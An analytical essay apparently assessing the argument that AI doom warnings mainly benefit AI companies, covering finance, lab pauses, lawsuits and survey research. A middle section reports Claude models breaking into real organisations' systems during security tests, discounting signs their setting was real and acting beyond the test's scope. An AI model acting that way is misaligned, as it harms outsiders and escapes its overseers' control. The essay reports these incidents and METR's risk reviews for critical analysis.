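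That guess leaves out mathematics, which he brought up himself in the same interview. Someone who keeps finding AI better than expected should raise their expectations until AI sometimes falls short of them. Karpf has raised his estimate of what AI can do now, but it isn't clear that he has also raised his estimate of what it will do next. He might answer that the stories he has in mind are about wealth and power, and that no theorem is relevant to those.

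### Why proving theorems is not unlimited power

Researchers who expect rapid progress in AI have made a serious argument for that answer, and have made it better than Karpf has. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can verify success and its performance on open-ended ones. Mathematics is the extreme case of a verifiable task. A program can try thousands of proofs and discard every one that fails the check, and developers can reward a model in training each time it succeeds. Nobody can write such a check for whether a foreign policy is good or a research question is worth asking.

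Kapoor and colleagues tested this by having leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the results. The experiment is an early one, and they plan to repeat it with better models. Given how the FrontierMath forecasts turned out, the gap may not last.

Their other reason is more durable. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in the technology itself. If an AI designed a cure for a disease tomorrow, doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait to see who got better, and regulators would have to decide whether it was safe. Faster discovery doesn't shorten that wait, although Kapoor and colleagues think people could redesign trials to take less time. To get from excellent mathematics to control of the world, a machine would have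 to get round all such obstacles, and the Riemann proof is very little evidence that it could.

They also write that many AI chief executives expect superintelligence to overcome these obstacles, as if it were "all powerful", and that "some of the AI industry's strongest critics share this worldview". *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. So people who know the technology well agree with Karpf that the two visions share a premise.

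Some of their views count against his, though. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. On their account, Karpf may be right that the progress in coding is "bounded", but those bounds already include a lot. Much of hacking is checkable, for instance, because an intruder can usually tell whether he has got in. An AI with such skills could do great damage even if it were still very bad at foreign policy.

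### Break-ins during security tests

Something like this happened on a small scale in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The testers had told Claude that it was working in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the environment connected to the open internet. The models were also running without their usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

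Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly too, because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly with the task. A skeptic could still blame human error alone. In *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), Anthropic names the models' two faults as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing in these four cases.

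Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is limited evidence that the behaviour is rare, because most of the transcripts came from settings where a model had no chance to do such a thing, and the company used Claude itself to review the suspicious ones. A separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, was less reassuring. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs.

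Karpf could fairly say that these incidents look like the harms he has warned about since 2023, in which people rely on a tool that doesn't behave as advertised. No superintelligence was involved, and better security would have prevented the four break-ins. His opponents can say that the incidents show misalignment in practice, because a system pursued its task in ways nobody intended and at the expense of strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training AI to succeed will make it pursue goals stubbornly, and the incidents fit that prediction. The incidents are much weaker evidence for the further claim that a model will have lasting aims of its own, since Claude was trying to finish a task people had given it.

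METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim is true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

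Karpf can cite this as support, because people who work professionally on AI risk examined some of the world's most advanced models and concluded that they were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. His opponents will object that the models are getting stronger, so their current weakness is a poor basis for reassurance. In November, METR examined the risk that AI will speed up AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

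## Whether warnings of doom help the AI companies

Karpf's claim that warnings of doom benefit the AI companies is about money and influence, and it could be true whatever AI turns out to be capable of. Investors have often funded technologies that never did what was predicted, and have sometimes overpaid for ones that did.

### From a story to a share price

Karpf's fullest account of how this works is his May 2025 post on OpenAI's purchase of Jony Ive's start-up, where he argued that the company needs a steady supply of exciting news to keep investors' money coming in. He compares those investors to players in a Keynesian beauty contest, the economist John Maynard Keynes's picture of the stock market, in which you win by guessing which faces the other players will pick, and your own taste hardly matters. An investor who thinks OpenAI's plans are nonsense may still buy in if she expects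 others to be excited. The news can therefore be fairly insubstantial, and Karpf points out that OpenAI already owned 23 percent of the start-up it was buying.

Karpf thinks this link between futurism and finance is fairly new. Alvin Toffler, who wrote the 1970 bestseller *Future Shock* with his wife Heidi, could make "fly-first-class money" on the lecture circuit. In the late 1990s George Gilder began recommending stocks in a newsletter, and his picks moved markets. Since then, he says, every Silicon Valley company has been two businesses, one that sells products and one that sells investors hopes about its shares, and the real money has come from the second.

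In *It's Giving Enron*, from 14 October 2025, Karpf described where he thought this had led. The chipmaker Nvidia had announced that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend the money on Nvidia's products. OpenAI had also agreed to buy $78 billion of chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, and would get a tenth of AMD in the deal. These arrangements reminded Karpf of Enron, the energy company whose accounts were too complicated for many bankers to follow, though he didn't call any of them fraud. He thought OpenAI would run into "hard accounting realities" unless it could "invent digital god" fairly soon. On this account, ordinary success wouldn't cover OpenAI's bills, so its finances depend on somebody believing that it will build an all-powerful AI.

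Karpf told Riley in November 2026 that SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business, is worth its price only if AI becomes 90 percent of the world economy and SpaceX becomes 90 percent of AI. He said much the same of Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. If those figures were literal, each company would have to make up 81 percent of the world economy, or 162 percent between them. Karpf was presumably exaggerating, but the two valuations can't both be right if each requires the company to dominate AI almost completely.

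Two months earlier, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had cited less extreme figures himself. He mentioned that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market, meaning the revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer. That is about a quarter of the world's yearly output, far below 90 percent. He also noted that Anthropic had managed two profitable quarters in a row, which fits a little poorly with an account in which AI companies depend on excitement. In *What kind of AI bubble are we in?*, a direct reply to the Enron post, the sociologist Mark Carrigan accepted the comparison with Enron's finances but was less convinced that the spending on data centres was irrational.

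Karpf makes a good case that AI companies need people to expect great things. But the great things in both posts are promises.

### How a warning could sell

Karpf briefly extended the argument to warnings in his September 2026 post about the alarm among AI insiders. He granted that they believed what they were saying, then wrote that "one byproduct of these dire warnings is yet another cycle of marketing hype". He cited the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who keeps pointing out that Sam Altman's talk of a technology powerful enough to end the world is a very good sales pitch. Karpf is harder on Altman than on the other worried insiders. He thinks that Dario Amodei believes what he writes, but that the same can't be said of Altman or Musk.

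The problem with this extension is that a warning, unlike a promise, works as a pitch only if the investor believes just half of it. He has to accept that AI will be enormously powerful but dismiss the claim that it will kill everyone, since extinction would make his investment worthless. Politicians are in a similar position. A lab leader gains if senators decide to consult him and loses if they decide that somebody should stop him. People often half-believe things, so the mechanism isn't silly, but a warning could help or hurt a company depending on which half its audience believes.

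A one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The signatures didn't frighten investors away, and Jacobin remarks that such talk "hasn't hurt business".

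Doom talk may not have helped business either, and may instead have been a consequence of the AI boom. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, offers this simpler explanation of why investment and doom talk rose together. In its account, ChatGPT attracted interest and money, and the rush to build more such systems then made people more worried about extinction.

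The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reports that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier that month, so the statement wasn't what got them into the White House. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told the newspaper that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then voiced their fears only in private. That suggests the fears weren't a sales pitch, which people don't usually keep private, but Hendrycks's group had organised the statement and he had reason to present it well.

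Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a clearer example of someone using predictions about AI to raise money. Goldman (2025), in *As AI bubble warnings mount*, describes how he turned a viral manifesto about the future of AI into the investment thesis of a hedge fund, which soon managed more than $1.5 billion. The manifesto predicted superintelligence within about a decade and discussed its dangers at length. But his investors were presumably attracted by the prediction, and a promoter of AI could have used it to raise money without mentioning the dangers.

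### Worried people who helped build the labs

There is better evidence that fear of AI helped the companies at the very beginning. When OpenAI's founders announced it in 2015, they said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI might benefit society, and "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society" if someone built or used it badly. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes this line to argue that boosters and people who warn of extinction both support a vision of AI with supreme powers. Richard Seymour writes in Jacobin that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

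Anthropic's early money came partly from people who were afraid of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, according to Anthropic's announcement. He had earlier helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose philanthropy has spent heavily on AI safety, also invested in the round.

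Fear leads to money here for a different reason than the one Levine gives. Levine's investor hears a warning and concludes that the product must be valuable. Many people who supported a safety-minded lab believed the warning, thought somebody would build the technology anyway, and wanted a careful company to build it first. Karpf has noticed this reasoning too, and writes that each lab leader has convinced himself that the fate of humanity depends on his own company winning. This reasoning explains how these companies started much better than it explains their current size, since Tallinn's round was tiny compared with the sums in the Nvidia deal.

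In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that became MIRI, and in 2008 he published a long chapter on AI as a global risk. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, so nobody can sensibly accuse him of inventing the danger to sell their products. In September 2026 Karpf wrote that rationalists "don't believe the government or civil society should intervene" to regulate AI. That is wrong about Yudkowsky, the most famous rationalist, who wants governments to halt the companies' work and in 2023 called a proposed six-month pause far too weak.

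Yudkowsky may still have helped the companies a great deal. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, had helped DeepMind find funding, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, so his tweet isn't strong evidence. But if he was even partly serious, one of the people who most wanted to prevent superintelligence helped to start the race for it. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* makes the related charge that doomers may have reached their conclusions in good faith while others exploit them. Yudkowsky's early start and his call for a ban are good evidence about his motives, but they don't show whom his warnings have helped.

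### What danger has cost the companies

Whether the warnings have helped the AI companies on balance also depends on any harm they have done them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode. The government then restricted OpenAI's models as well (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). A company would not normally want its marketing to lead to the loss of its best products for nearly three weeks. It is hard to say how much warnings of extinction contributed, though, because an official can worry about hackers using AI without believing in superintelligence. A cynic might also argue that a government ban advertises how powerful a product is.

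Public Citizen and other nonprofits used the warnings more directly in a lawsuit they filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, and want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The suit may well fail, but warnings that promote the companies' technology also give plaintiffs something to quote against them in court.

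Karpf thinks Anthropic has nonetheless found a way to benefit politically. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside every leading lab, common rules for labs in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf called these potentially good ideas that all happen to benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require its rivals to do the testing it already does. He was scathing about the evaluators, arguing that supervisors inside banks can do some good because they are backed by a government that can impose fines, whereas an evaluator working inside Anthropic for a fifth of the pay of the people around her will eventually apply for a job there. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books.

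The point about evaluators is strong, and METR's recent work partly supports it. METR has criticised Anthropic sharply, but at least one of its reviews appeared on terms that gave Anthropic a veto. Karpf's suggestion that the whole plan favours Anthropic is less certain. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed the call to slow down within a day of its release, which they would be unlikely to do if it mainly helped a competitor. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which profits when everyone builds faster, disagreed with the call.

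Karpf also proposed a test of Amodei's sincerity, or at least of his priorities. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a summary for his newsletter, he observed that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic was still preparing that sale in November. But on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei said no incident had prompted these decisions.

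The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Even these forecasters, who are themselves frightened of AI, expect it to give the world almost no extra time to prepare. But a company can sacrifice a lot and achieve very little, especially when it acts alone. Six weeks matters to a firm that is in a race and about to ask the public for money, so the delay is some evidence that Amodei's worry affects what Anthropic does, though weaker evidence than a postponed share sale would have been. Investors also value a reputation for caution, and Karpf had said only that the worry takes "a back seat" to commercial ambition, which a six-week pause hardly disproves.

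### Whether doom talk distracts from present harms

Critics often add, as Seymour does in *Jacobin*, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* examines, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

Karpf comes close to this charge but doesn't make it. He thought the 2023 pause letter focused on the wrong kind of failure, and he has complained that longtermists care only about extinction. Those are criticisms of what doomers themselves worry about. In the posts discussed here, he doesn't claim that their warnings make anyone else care less about other harms, and in September 2026 he told readers to "treat these warnings as another argument for halting the data center buildout". His own worries are more immediate. That same week, he described an email from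 an AI agent called Hajin, which offered to cut a clip from his podcast for $20. The pitch was so well personalised that he expected "an avalanche of this crap".

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or played up its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In general, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

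This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that readers frightened by warnings of AI doom stop caring about biased software. It is weaker evidence about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A person can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings. Participants also saw only a few headlines in a survey, which is much less exposure than years of coverage.

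*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that a warning might still distract from current harms if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly plays down those harms. But the paper doubts that companies use warnings of doom this way on purpose. It takes OpenAI's agreements as a sign that the company wants to restrict discussion of all harms, which would be strange if the company found warnings of doom useful.

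An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could also test whether warnings benefit AI companies. Researchers could show investors a warning, a promise or neither, and ask what they would pay for shares in an AI company. Until someone does this, the claim that warnings help companies raise money depends mostly on anecdotes.

### Judging a warning that helps the person who gives it

In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) define hype as speculative, industry-led stories that make AI seem transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. They think critics should focus on the effects of these stories rather than their accuracy, because the stories concentrate money and power in the AI industry and leave the public with little say. In their view, teaching people to spot false claims won't fix this, so opponents should attack the legitimacy of those who promote the hype and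 organise against them.

This is close to Karpf's view of futurity, and their definition is useful for telling warnings apart. Yudkowsky thinks AI is transformative, but he denies that superintelligence is inevitable or that we need it urgently. A lab leader who says that someone will build it, so it had better be us, fits all three parts of the definition. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue much more broadly, in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, that even well-meant protest against "AI" as a single thing can validate the story of a threat, which tech leaders use to exaggerate their products' powers and market value. If so, the person spraying the slogan on a window in Montréal is also promoting the companies, and it is hard to see how anyone could object to AI without doing the same.

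A warning of doom can be sincere and true even if it helps sell a product. But the speaker's gain affects how far we should trust their word. If a lab would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, the warning isn't evidence either way. Outsiders can, however, check arguments and test results without trusting anyone's motives.

We should discount reassurance from the labs for the same reason, since a company has at least as much to gain from saying that its product is safe. We should also be careful with the charge of hype. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, observes that anyone who wants to dismiss claims about powerful AI can call them a Silicon Valley marketing ploy. This is especially persuasive after Theranos, the start-up that exaggerated what its technology could do, and it persuades people whether or not the claims are true.

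A warning is more convincing when the speaker sacrifices something to make it. Karpf doesn't see Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as much of a sacrifice, because he expected Coxon to have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. He would be more impressed by support for harsh penalties. In his newsletter, Karpf argues that AI companies would soon slow down if the law made them liable when their products hack websites, and he predicts that they will never ask for such a law. Anthropic, whose models have already broken into other organisations' systems, could prove him wrong by asking for one.
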